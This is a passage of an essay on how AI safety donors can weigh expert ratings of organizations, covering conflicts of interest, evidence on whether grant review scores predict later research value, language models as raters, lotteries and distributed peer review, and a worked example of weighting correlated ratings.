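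Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) reports Li's own caution that bias might do more harm than expertise does good in other settings, such as financial regulation. For AI safety, her study is a reasonable argument against excluding everyone who shares a specialty with an applicant. It gives little support to letting partners, housemates or employees vote, especially if they can still answer questions, as SFF's conflicted recommenders did.

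### When AI company staff become donors

Conflicts of interest involving AI companies became more important in 2025 and 2026 as their employees grew rich enough to be major donors. According to *Closing the LTFF*, other funders were very interested in how to spend billions of these employees' dollars on philanthropy, and the fund's managers regularly advised new funds. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made much of this wealth easier to value.

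A researcher at a safety nonprofit may now hope that Anthropic's staff will support her employer. If a donor asks her to rate a group that campaigns against Anthropic, she has a reason to be careful about praising it. The LTFF's 2020 draft addressed a similar conflict by advising managers to consider disclosing their relationship with an applicant who might donate to one of the managers' own projects.

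The donors also have a stake. Suppose the donor choosing between the interpretability group and the group that drafts AI legislation works at Anthropic and owns $10 million of its shares. A law that lowered the share price by 1% would cost her $100,000, as much as she planned to give away. She might sincerely think the legislative group was less promising without noticing how much that conclusion favored her own finances.

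Pledging the shares to charity would reduce this conflict but not remove it. If she had promised to give away 80% of them, she would bear only $20,000 of the loss, and the other $80,000 would come out of her future donations. She would then have an unselfish reason to oppose the law, since a higher share price means more money for AI safety.

Some financial conflicts are easier to deal with. When the LTFF closed, its managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had started. *Closing the LTFF* reports that Lightcone agreed to waive its usual 5% fee so that the arrangement wouldn't look like a conflict of interest.

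## Whether ratings predict later value

Unreliable or biased ratings can still be useful if higher-rated projects tend to turn out better. This is easiest to check in science funding, where researchers can count the papers, citations and patents that follow a grant. These are rough measures of value, but donors have no measures as good for AI safety.

### NIH scores and later citations

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest study of this kind, covering more than 130,000 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score that ranks it against others from the same committee, where 0 is the best. Li and Agha compared these scores with the number of papers that acknowledged each grant within five years and the number of citations those papers had received by 2013. A score one standard deviation worse, or about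 10 percentile points, was associated with 19% fewer citations.

Scientists' reputations might raise both their scores and their citations, regardless of the quality of their proposals. To account for this, Li and Agha compared applicants whom the same committee had judged in the same year, and adjusted for their publications, past grants, qualifications and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. Most of the scores' ability to predict citations therefore came from information that a donor could not have found in a CV.

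Reviewers were particularly good at spotting exceptional work. Grants that scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants that scored near 10, a difference as large as the average grant's total output of such papers. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, which means that NIH staff had probably funded them out of the usual order. These grants did better than expected from their scores, so the staff seem to have had good reasons.

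Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much less favorable conclusion. NIH's funding cutoff was by then rarely worse than 20, so they kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Using the score to choose between a grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half would identify the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% earned no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could just identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery.

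They also cite two smaller studies that found no link. One, by Danthi and colleagues, covered 1,492 grants from NIH's heart and lung institute and looked at papers and citations. The other covered just over 400 renewed grants at another NIH institute and looked only at papers.

### Why the studies seem to conflict

The two analyses of the large dataset report nearly the same link, one as "19% fewer citations" and the other as "1% of the variation." The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 19% is about 54 citations, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This implies a correlation of about 0.09, which when squared gives just under 1% of the variance.

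A link this weak is little help in predicting how any one grant will turn out, but it can matter to a funder that makes thousands. If a funder can afford only half of a strong shortlist, funding the better-scoring half should bring roughly 45 more citations per grant (about 15%) than choosing at random. Whether that justifies the reviewers' time is debatable.

Fang and colleagues also found that only grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than every group with a worse score, and concluded that scores from 3 to 20 were uninformative. But this test compares each score with the next one, and adjacent scores differed by only about 10 citations on average. With about 5,000 grants at each score, the standard error of that difference is about 12, so the test would usually miss it. A grant that scored 3 could still be noticeably better than one that scored 20.

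None of these studies could measure what the rejected proposals would have achieved. This probably makes reviewers look worse at predicting value than they were, for the same reason that reviewers seem to agree less when a study includes only strong proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09 among the top 20% corresponds to about 0.19 among all applications. Reviewers could be fairly good at screening out weak proposals and still add little when choosing among the best. However, the calculation assumes that the pattern among funded grants continues among rejected ones, and the data would not include any brilliant work that NIH turned down.

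Sample size may explain one of the two null results. If the true correlation were 0.09, a study of 400 grants would miss it more than half the time. But a study the size of the heart and lung one, with 1,492 grants, would miss it only about 7% of the time, so the correlation was probably weaker among those grants than in NIH as a whole.

### Does it help if the reviewer knows the subject?

The NIH studies used a committee's combined score, so they can't show whether some reviewers predicted better than others. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) uses each reviewer's scores, from 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. To try to correct for the missing outcomes of rejected proposals, it estimates each proposal's chance of winning funding and uses that estimate to adjust the link between scores and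 results among the winners. The correction relies on the plausible but hard-to-verify assumption that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals get funded but not how good the research is.

The study measured expertise by comparing the text of each proposal with the reviewer's publications. Scores in general were poor predictors of later papers, citations and attention outside academia. Only scores from reviewers who knew the specific subject predicted these outcomes. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but they were no better at predicting results.

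This supports asking people who know the work rather than relying on a famous name. But the experts made larger errors on average than other reviewers. Their low scores were usually about right, but the proposals they scored highest often did much worse than they expected. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own subject or deliberately promote it. Some of the error could also be the winner's curse.

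In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, specialists rated proposals close to their own work lower than other evaluators did. Both results can be true, because an expert can mark most proposals down and still be too generous to a few favorites. If AI safety experts behave similarly, a donor should give more weight to an expert's rejection than to an expert's enthusiasm.

The foundation took expertise into account when it assigned reviewers, so experts may have received proposals whose success was easier to predict. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, a trial planned for December 2025 to January 2026, avoids this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random.

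*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared people's forecasts with the results of 100 social science projects. The average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect, though people tended to overestimate its size. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the particular field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so a donor who picked the most confident person would have done worse than one who ignored confidence. Some forecasters did well across many studies, which supports looking for judges with good records.

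### The Unjournal's paid evaluations

The Unjournal, which has received money from SFF and the LTFF, pays experts to evaluate research relevant to global priorities, mostly in economics and other social sciences. It usually asks two people to evaluate each paper and publishes what they write. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, analyzed 95 evaluations of 49 papers. Agreement depended heavily on what the evaluators were scoring:

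| What they scored | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| Methods | 0.54 |
| Overall quality | 0.52 |
| Journal tier the paper will reach | 0.41 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.34 |
| Journal tier the paper deserves | 0.32 |
| Contribution to knowledge and practice | 0.19 |
| Openness and replicability | 0.03 |

As in the mock NIH reviews, evaluators agreed less about what research contributes than about more technical matters. Agreement on overall quality was only 0.22 for papers on catastrophic risk and related topics, but there were only four such papers. Evaluators also gave 90% intervals for their scores, and a second evaluator's best estimate of overall quality fell inside the first's interval only 65% of the time.

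The journal tiers run from 0 to 5. On average, evaluators thought a paper deserved 3.85 and would reach 3.88, so they didn't expect journals to be systematically unfair to these papers. The predictions can eventually be checked against where the papers are published, but as of October 2025 Reinstein had not yet done this. Even a close match would mainly be evidence that the evaluators can predict what other reviewers like, because a journal's decision rests on the opinions of its own reviewers.

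### Language models as raters

Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave The Unjournal's instructions to GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, and compared its scores for 45 papers with human scores. Two human evaluators' rankings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.43, and the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.52 with the average human score. Adjusting for the noise that averaging removes reduces the 0.52 to 0.44, so the model agreed with a human about as well as another human did.

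The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.52 ran from 0.26 to 0.70. The model rarely gave very high or very low scores, scored papers about six points higher than the experts on average, and missed some of their main criticisms. Its training data may also have included some of the papers or discussions of them. On the other hand, Klotzbücher and colleagues used a single prompt, and models have improved a great deal since. A rater that costs a few dollars per paper could be useful to a donor who can't afford several experts. But the comparison measures only agreement with the experts, so the model could be making the same mistakes they do.

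*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) summarizes two 2025 studies that compared models' judgments with later outcomes. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four models rate 1,220 economics papers, and the ratings broadly matched the rankings of the journals that published the papers. Zhang and colleagues had models compare AI conference papers in pairs, which identified highly cited papers better than rating-based methods did.

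In both studies, the models showed signs of favoring papers from prestigious institutions. Such papers may get into better journals and attract more citations partly because of that prestige. A model that shares this bias will look more accurate on these tests without being a better judge of the research.

### What became of early LTFF grants

No one appears to have tested whether AI safety organizations with higher ratings go on to reduce more risk. The closest thing is a review of grants, not all for AI safety, that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), its managers chose 21 grantees in the second round through independent voting and discussion, and gave them $875,150 in total.

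At least two years later, Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched online for what the grantees had produced and judged it against what the fund could have expected:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
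| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 17 grants he could judge had done at least as well as expected. The true share could be from 48% to 74%, depending on how the other six turned out. He first suspected that grantees with little online presence had failed, but when he followed up, he found that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

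One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. But Sempere thought the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, and he couldn't measure those effects. In the other example he published, a $50,000 grant for a community center in Moscow, he relied partly on the organizer's own account.

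Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This suggests that a donor can learn something from a track record, but his review doesn't test the managers' ratings, because it covers only grants they approved and doesn't compare the ones they strongly favored with the ones they barely accepted. If the managers kept their original votes, they could make that comparison. With only 17 grants, though, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to stand out clearly from chance.

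### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff often recorded forecasts when they recommended a grant, such as a 60% chance that the grantee would hire certain staff within a few months. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts across all the causes Open Philanthropy funded. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers the 743 that staff had marked true or false.

He used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a true event as 1 and a false one as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average of 0.217 was only a little better than that.

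The forecasters were mostly well calibrated, so events they thought 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. Forecasts above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight. The bigger weakness was that the forecasts didn't distinguish well between events that happened and events that didn't. Prieto notes that most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, so more careful ones might have done better.

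The people who made the forecasts usually scored them too, and could have been too generous. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. Slow feedback is also a problem for GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, mostly in global health. When it reviewed 660 forecasts about its own grants from 2021 to 2023, only 198 had results.

An AI safety donor would learn little about impact even from excellent forecasting scores. A grantmaker might correctly predict that a group will hire three researchers and publish two papers, but be wrong about whether the papers make AI safer.

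### Why later reputation is a poor test

Some of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were about opinions. It gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years, and an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. When such forecasts come true, they may show only that people haven't changed their minds, but they are tempting in AI safety because nobody can measure success directly.

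If an expert rates 20 organizations in 2024 and again in 2026, closely matching scores don't show that the 2024 ratings predicted success, because she may only have kept her opinion. Having a different expert do the 2026 ratings helps less if the second expert is a friend of the first or has heard her views.

A rating can also create the reputation that later seems to confirm it. An organization with a high rating gets money, hires good people and trains some of the next generation of raters, while one with a low rating may close. Two years later, the highly rated organization will have the better reputation, even if both were equally promising at the start. In the Dutch grant study, the narrow winners' later funding would seem to confirm the reviewers' judgment, but their publications and citations didn't confirm it.

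Citations partly share this problem, since scientists tend to cite people they have heard of. But scientists all over the world can cite the papers an NIH grant funded, and most of them never saw the grant's score. An AI safety organization's reputation may depend on a few dozen people, including those who funded it.

When supporters of an organization admit that it disappointed them, their admission is more informative to a donor than their praise, because they have every reason to keep thinking well of it. Soares's statement that MIRI's later research had "largely failed" is better evidence than praise from MIRI's leaders would have been. Events that raters can't influence are also a fairer test of their ratings than the raters' later opinions. For example, the progress of deep learning, which was central to the Open Philanthropy advisors' doubts about MIRI's work, doesn't depend on what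 anyone thinks of MIRI.

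## How to collect ratings and how much weight to give them

Even ratings that predict value only weakly should change a donor's opinion a little. The size of the change depends on how much the organizations differ, how large the raters' errors are, and whether the raters tend to make the same errors.

### From a first guess to a new estimate

Suppose our donor gives every organization on her list a 5 out of 10 before she sees any ratings. Their true quality varies around 5 with a variance of 1, so a typical organization is about a point better or worse. One rater's score has an error variance of 4, so it typically misses by about two points. She should move toward the raters' average, but only part of the way:

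new estimate = first guess + weight × (average rating − first guess)

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + error variance of the average)

Each 1 in the second formula is the variance in true quality. If raters err independently, averaging three of them cuts the error variance from 4 to 1.33, which gives a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 1.33), or 0.43. Averaging twelve cuts it to 0.33, which gives a weight of 0.75. An average rating of 7 should move her estimate from 5 to 5.9 if it comes from three raters and to 6.5 if it comes from twelve.

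Now suppose the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.4. Each rater's error then has a part that all of them share, with a variance of 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, and a private part with a variance of 2.4. Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the error variance is 1.6 + 2.4/n for n raters:

| Raters | Weight, independent errors | Weight, errors correlated at 0.4 | Independent raters they are worth |
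|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.38 | 2.5 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives this kind of limit in general. In the example, even a thousand raters provide less information than three independent ones would.

Shared errors also make raters look more reliable than they are. Here, two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.52, but it would be 0.20 if their errors were independent. A donor who treated 0.52 as the reliability in the Spearman-Brown formula would give twelve raters a weight of 0.93 instead of the correct 0.36.

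Raters can share an error because they read the same misleading paper, admire the same founder, or heard the same colleague's verdict, as in a deference cascade. They may also share a mistaken belief about how AI will develop. A donor can't determine from the scores alone how strongly the raters' errors are correlated, so she should try several values. At a correlation of 0.2, the weight on the ratings can't exceed 0.56, and at 0.6 it can't exceed 0.29.

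*Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgments in medicine, and higher ones in sports forecasting, and suggests that consulting many experts often isn't worth it. Some of that agreement presumably comes from the experts being right. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes a study of 1,561 grant reviews in which averaging more than four reviewers did little to improve predictions of the funding board's decision, which isn't the same as the value of the research.

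The donor should also check what scores these raters usually give. If their average across organizations is 7, a 7 is no reason to raise her estimate.

### Choosing raters and hiding names

The best way past the 0.38 limit is to ask people who make different mistakes. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.4 among insiders and among mainstream reviewers, but 0.1 between the groups. Ratings from two insiders and two mainstream reviewers should then together get a weight of 0.38, the same as ratings from an unlimited number of insiders. With six raters from each group, the weight would rise to 0.45.

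This assumes that outsiders are as accurate as insiders. If outsiders' error variance were 8 instead of 4, the mixed group of four should get a weight of 0.30, slightly less than the 0.31 for four insiders. Mixing is therefore safer for judging technical quality than for judging relevance to risk, which many outsiders have never studied. Mixing also takes more time, because outsiders need to learn what the organization is trying to do.

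Hiding names helps keep prestige from influencing ratings, as it strongly did in Huber and colleagues' experiment. But raters who don't know whose work they are judging can't use what they know about the team or declare a conflict of interest. The European Southern Observatory left names on proposals in a trial partly so that reviewers could declare conflicts, according to Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*. A funder could get some of both benefits by having raters score an anonymous paper or plan, then revealing the name and asking for a second score. This won't work for an organization's whole record, which most insiders would recognize.

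### What to ask

Raters should score technical quality and relevance to risk separately, so that a skeptic's doubts about the danger don't hide what they think of the experiments. The Unjournal's evaluators agreed much more about methods than about a paper's contribution, so the two scores may also deserve different weights. But a rater's opinion on one question can still influence their answer to the other, which is known as a halo effect. Having different people answer each question would help, but requires more raters. In a related approach, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, began introducing changes in October 2026 that include a trial of scoring several criteria and weighting them to suit each program's aims.

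Recording each rater's beliefs about AI lets a donor see whether a low score comes from long timelines or from weak work. But if she then uses only the six raters on a twelve-person panel who share her outlook, individual errors cancel out less. If those errors are independent, the weight she should give the panel's average falls from 0.75 to 0.60. Using the smaller group makes sense only if beliefs about AI explain much of the disagreement among raters.

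Raters should also list all their ties, including ones they consider harmless. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review* (2026) tells reviewers to declare only conflicts that they feel prevent an objective opinion, which leaves that judgment to the person whose objectivity is in question. Full lists are more intrusive, and in a small field they can identify an anonymous rater.

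A donor should also ask raters what their scores are based on. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats shared information as a reason experts' opinions depend on one another, and asking is the most direct way to find out what information raters share. Some raters won't remember where they got an opinion, though, and others will have promised not to say.

### Scoring before discussion, repeating items and publishing the spread

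Raters should submit scores before they talk, because discussion can create agreement within a group without bringing different groups closer, as it did in the mock NIH panels. Wang describes another study, in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. At ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, discussion reduced the spread in the ranks reviewers gave a proposal only from 2.59 to 2.40, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

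A funder would do better to let raters discuss their scores, because discussion lets them share facts that only one of them knew. It can keep the scores from before and after the discussion and ask anyone who changed a score what they had learned.

A funder can measure how noisy ratings are by having each rater score a few organizations twice. If 12 raters each score 20 organizations and then score three of them again, the funder gets 36 pairs of scores for 15% more work. Half the average squared difference within a pair estimates the variance of the noise, typically to within about 25%. This method doesn't detect mistakes that a rater makes both times.

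Publishing the spread of scores lets a donor distinguish an organization that every rater gives a 6 from one that half the raters give a 9 and half give a 3. With few raters, publishing every score is better than publishing a standard deviation, because the estimate is so imprecise. If the true standard deviation is 2, the one calculated from three scores can easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5. However, an organization may be able to work out who gave it a low score, which could make raters less candid.

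A wide spread of ratings isn't a sign of hidden merit, at least in machine learning papers. Wang tested which rule would best have picked out future highly cited papers from 10,625 that the conference ICLR had rejected. For each year, the number of papers picked was 10% of the number accepted. Picking by average score beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points. Picking papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average, did no better than the lottery.

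This weakens the case for following the most enthusiastic reviewer, but that case depends on rare successes, which average citations could miss. Reviewers might also take more care over their only chance to overrule a panel than over a high score.

### Drawing lots among near-equals

When scores can't separate the best candidates, some funders choose among them at random. In 2022 the British Academy, which funds humanities and social science, began checking its small-grant applications against a quality threshold and drawing lots among the roughly 60% that passed. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round. The share of researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% among applicants and from 11% to 17% among award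 holders. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so the change in award holders seems to have come mostly from the change in who applied. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it was too early to judge the resulting research.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, ran a better test of whether a jury's final choice adds anything. From 2017, a jury for its program of risky projects chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then drew the same number again by lottery from all the eligible proposals, including the jury's choices. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. But the program funded only 183 projects, including those from before the lottery, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

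The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrower lottery, described in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021). The foundation estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal and draws lots only among those whose range crosses the funding line. Its rules for the April 2026 call still allowed for random selection. A German program for innovation in higher education held its lottery before review. In 2024 it drew 500 of about 6,000 short outlines, and only those applicants could submit full proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this cost 68% less than reviewing full proposals from everyone. Holding the lottery first saves the most work, but it rejects ideas regardless of their quality.

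*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder who fully trusts a statistical model of its scores can always do at least as well on average without a lottery as with one. The case for lotteries is that funders often can't trust such a model, that panels waste time on tiny differences between proposals, and that reviewers can't favor friends in a random draw.

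Lotteries can also make small differences in scores matter more than they should. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) reports that changing one review by one point sometimes changed an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points, because it moved them past the cutoff for entering the draw. It proposes making the chance rise steadily with the score, so four candidates for two grants might have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

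In AI safety, a lottery would best suit large calls for small grants, like those the Long-Term Future Fund used to make. It would stop personal ties from deciding between similarly strong applications. Because chance alone would separate winners from losers, a funder could also compare them years later to learn what its grants had changed, which is evidence the field lacks. Before the draw, the funder would have to remove any project that might do harm.

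A lottery makes less sense for established organizations, which are few and need to know whether they can pay their staff next year. If two organizations look equal to a donor, tossing a coin is no worse than deliberating for another month, but she could also split the money.

### Letting applicants rate one another

In distributed review, every grant applicant must rate some of the other applications. Astronomers developed the method to cope with requests for telescope time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* describes ESO's trial, in which 172 volunteers graded one another's proposals. Agreement about which proposals belonged in the top quarter was about 40%, the same as for panels and better than the 25% expected by chance. At ALMA, which now uses the method for nearly all proposals, the spread in ranks was 2.63, almost the same as for panels before discussion.

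The Volkswagen Foundation had humanities applicants review one another's proposals, and an ordinary panel also reviewed all 140. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that the applicants chose ten proposals and the panel eleven, with only three in common. Chance would produce about one. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* calls the agreement high because eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage, which is a much easier test. When the researchers resampled the data, only about 5.5 of the applicants' ten choices were typically chosen again. Differences between proposals explained 9% of the variation in scores, while differences between reviewers explained 20%.

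Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* reports that a UKRI pilot of the method cut the wait for a decision by 53% to 65%.

An applicant may mark down rivals, so UKRI splits applications into two pools and has the applicants in each pool rate only applications from the other. It also avoids having two applicants rate each other, bars reviewers from rating applications from their own institution, and can reject the application of anyone who gives low scores without justification.

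These protections need a lot of applicants. If each applicant rates eight people in the other pool and is rated by a different eight, to avoid reciprocal pairs, each pool must have at least 16 members. The call therefore needs at least 32 applicants, and excluding colleagues and friends would raise that number. A call as large as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project could easily meet that minimum, but one for groups working on a single theoretical problem might attract only ten applicants.

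CoARA's *Distributed Peer-Review* (2026), a guide from a coalition for reforming research assessment, warns that applicants who review each other's proposals in niche fields may know each other and show favoritism or retaliate. Having applicants review proposals from a separate pool doesn't solve this, because they can still favor friends or retaliate against people in that pool. AI safety applicants are also mostly insiders, so adding more of them as reviewers would do little to correct errors they share.

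A mixed system looks more promising for large funding calls. UKRI has used applicants' ratings to shortlist proposals for an independent panel. An AI safety funder could do the same, with mainstream reviewers on the panel.

### Reading one set of ratings

Suppose our donor persuades three insiders and three mainstream reviewers to score her two organizations on how much good another $100,000 would do. They score separately, before any discussion, and say what they relied on. All six have read the legislative group's bills. Their knowledge of the interpretability group varies more:

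| Rater | Interpretability group | Basis for that score | Legislative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider 1 | 9 | Used to work there | 6 |
| Insider 2 | 9 | Heard about it from Insider 1 | 7 |
| Insider 3 | 9 | Heard about it from Insider 1 | 7 |
| Mainstream reviewer 1 | 7 | Repeated one of its experiments | 8 |
| Mainstream reviewer 2 | 6 | Read two of its papers | 6 |
| Mainstream reviewer 3 | 8 | Knows the founder's reputation | 5 |

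The interpretability group's average rating is 8.0 and the legislative group's is 6.5, but this lead is less clear than it looks. Only three of the raters examined the interpretability group's work for themselves, and those three gave the group an average of 7.3.

The donor starts from 5, the average score these raters give to organizations of this kind. She uses the same error variance of 4, with correlations of 0.4 within each type of rater and 0.1 between types. The interpretability group's three scores get a weight of 0.35, which moves her estimate for it to 5.8. The legislative group's six scores get a weight of 0.42, which moves her estimate for it to 5.6. The interpretability group's lead has shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.2, and the group has only about a 57% chance of being the better choice.

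Even that depends on the score from Insider 1, who used to work at the interpretability group. Without it, the group's estimate falls to 5.4, and the legislative group is ahead. More ratings from people who know Insider 1 wouldn't help. The donor should call Insider 1 and ask for specific examples of the team's work that an outsider could check, then ask both groups what they would do with her $100,000. If she still can't choose between them, she can split the money, since the ratings don't clearly favor either group.
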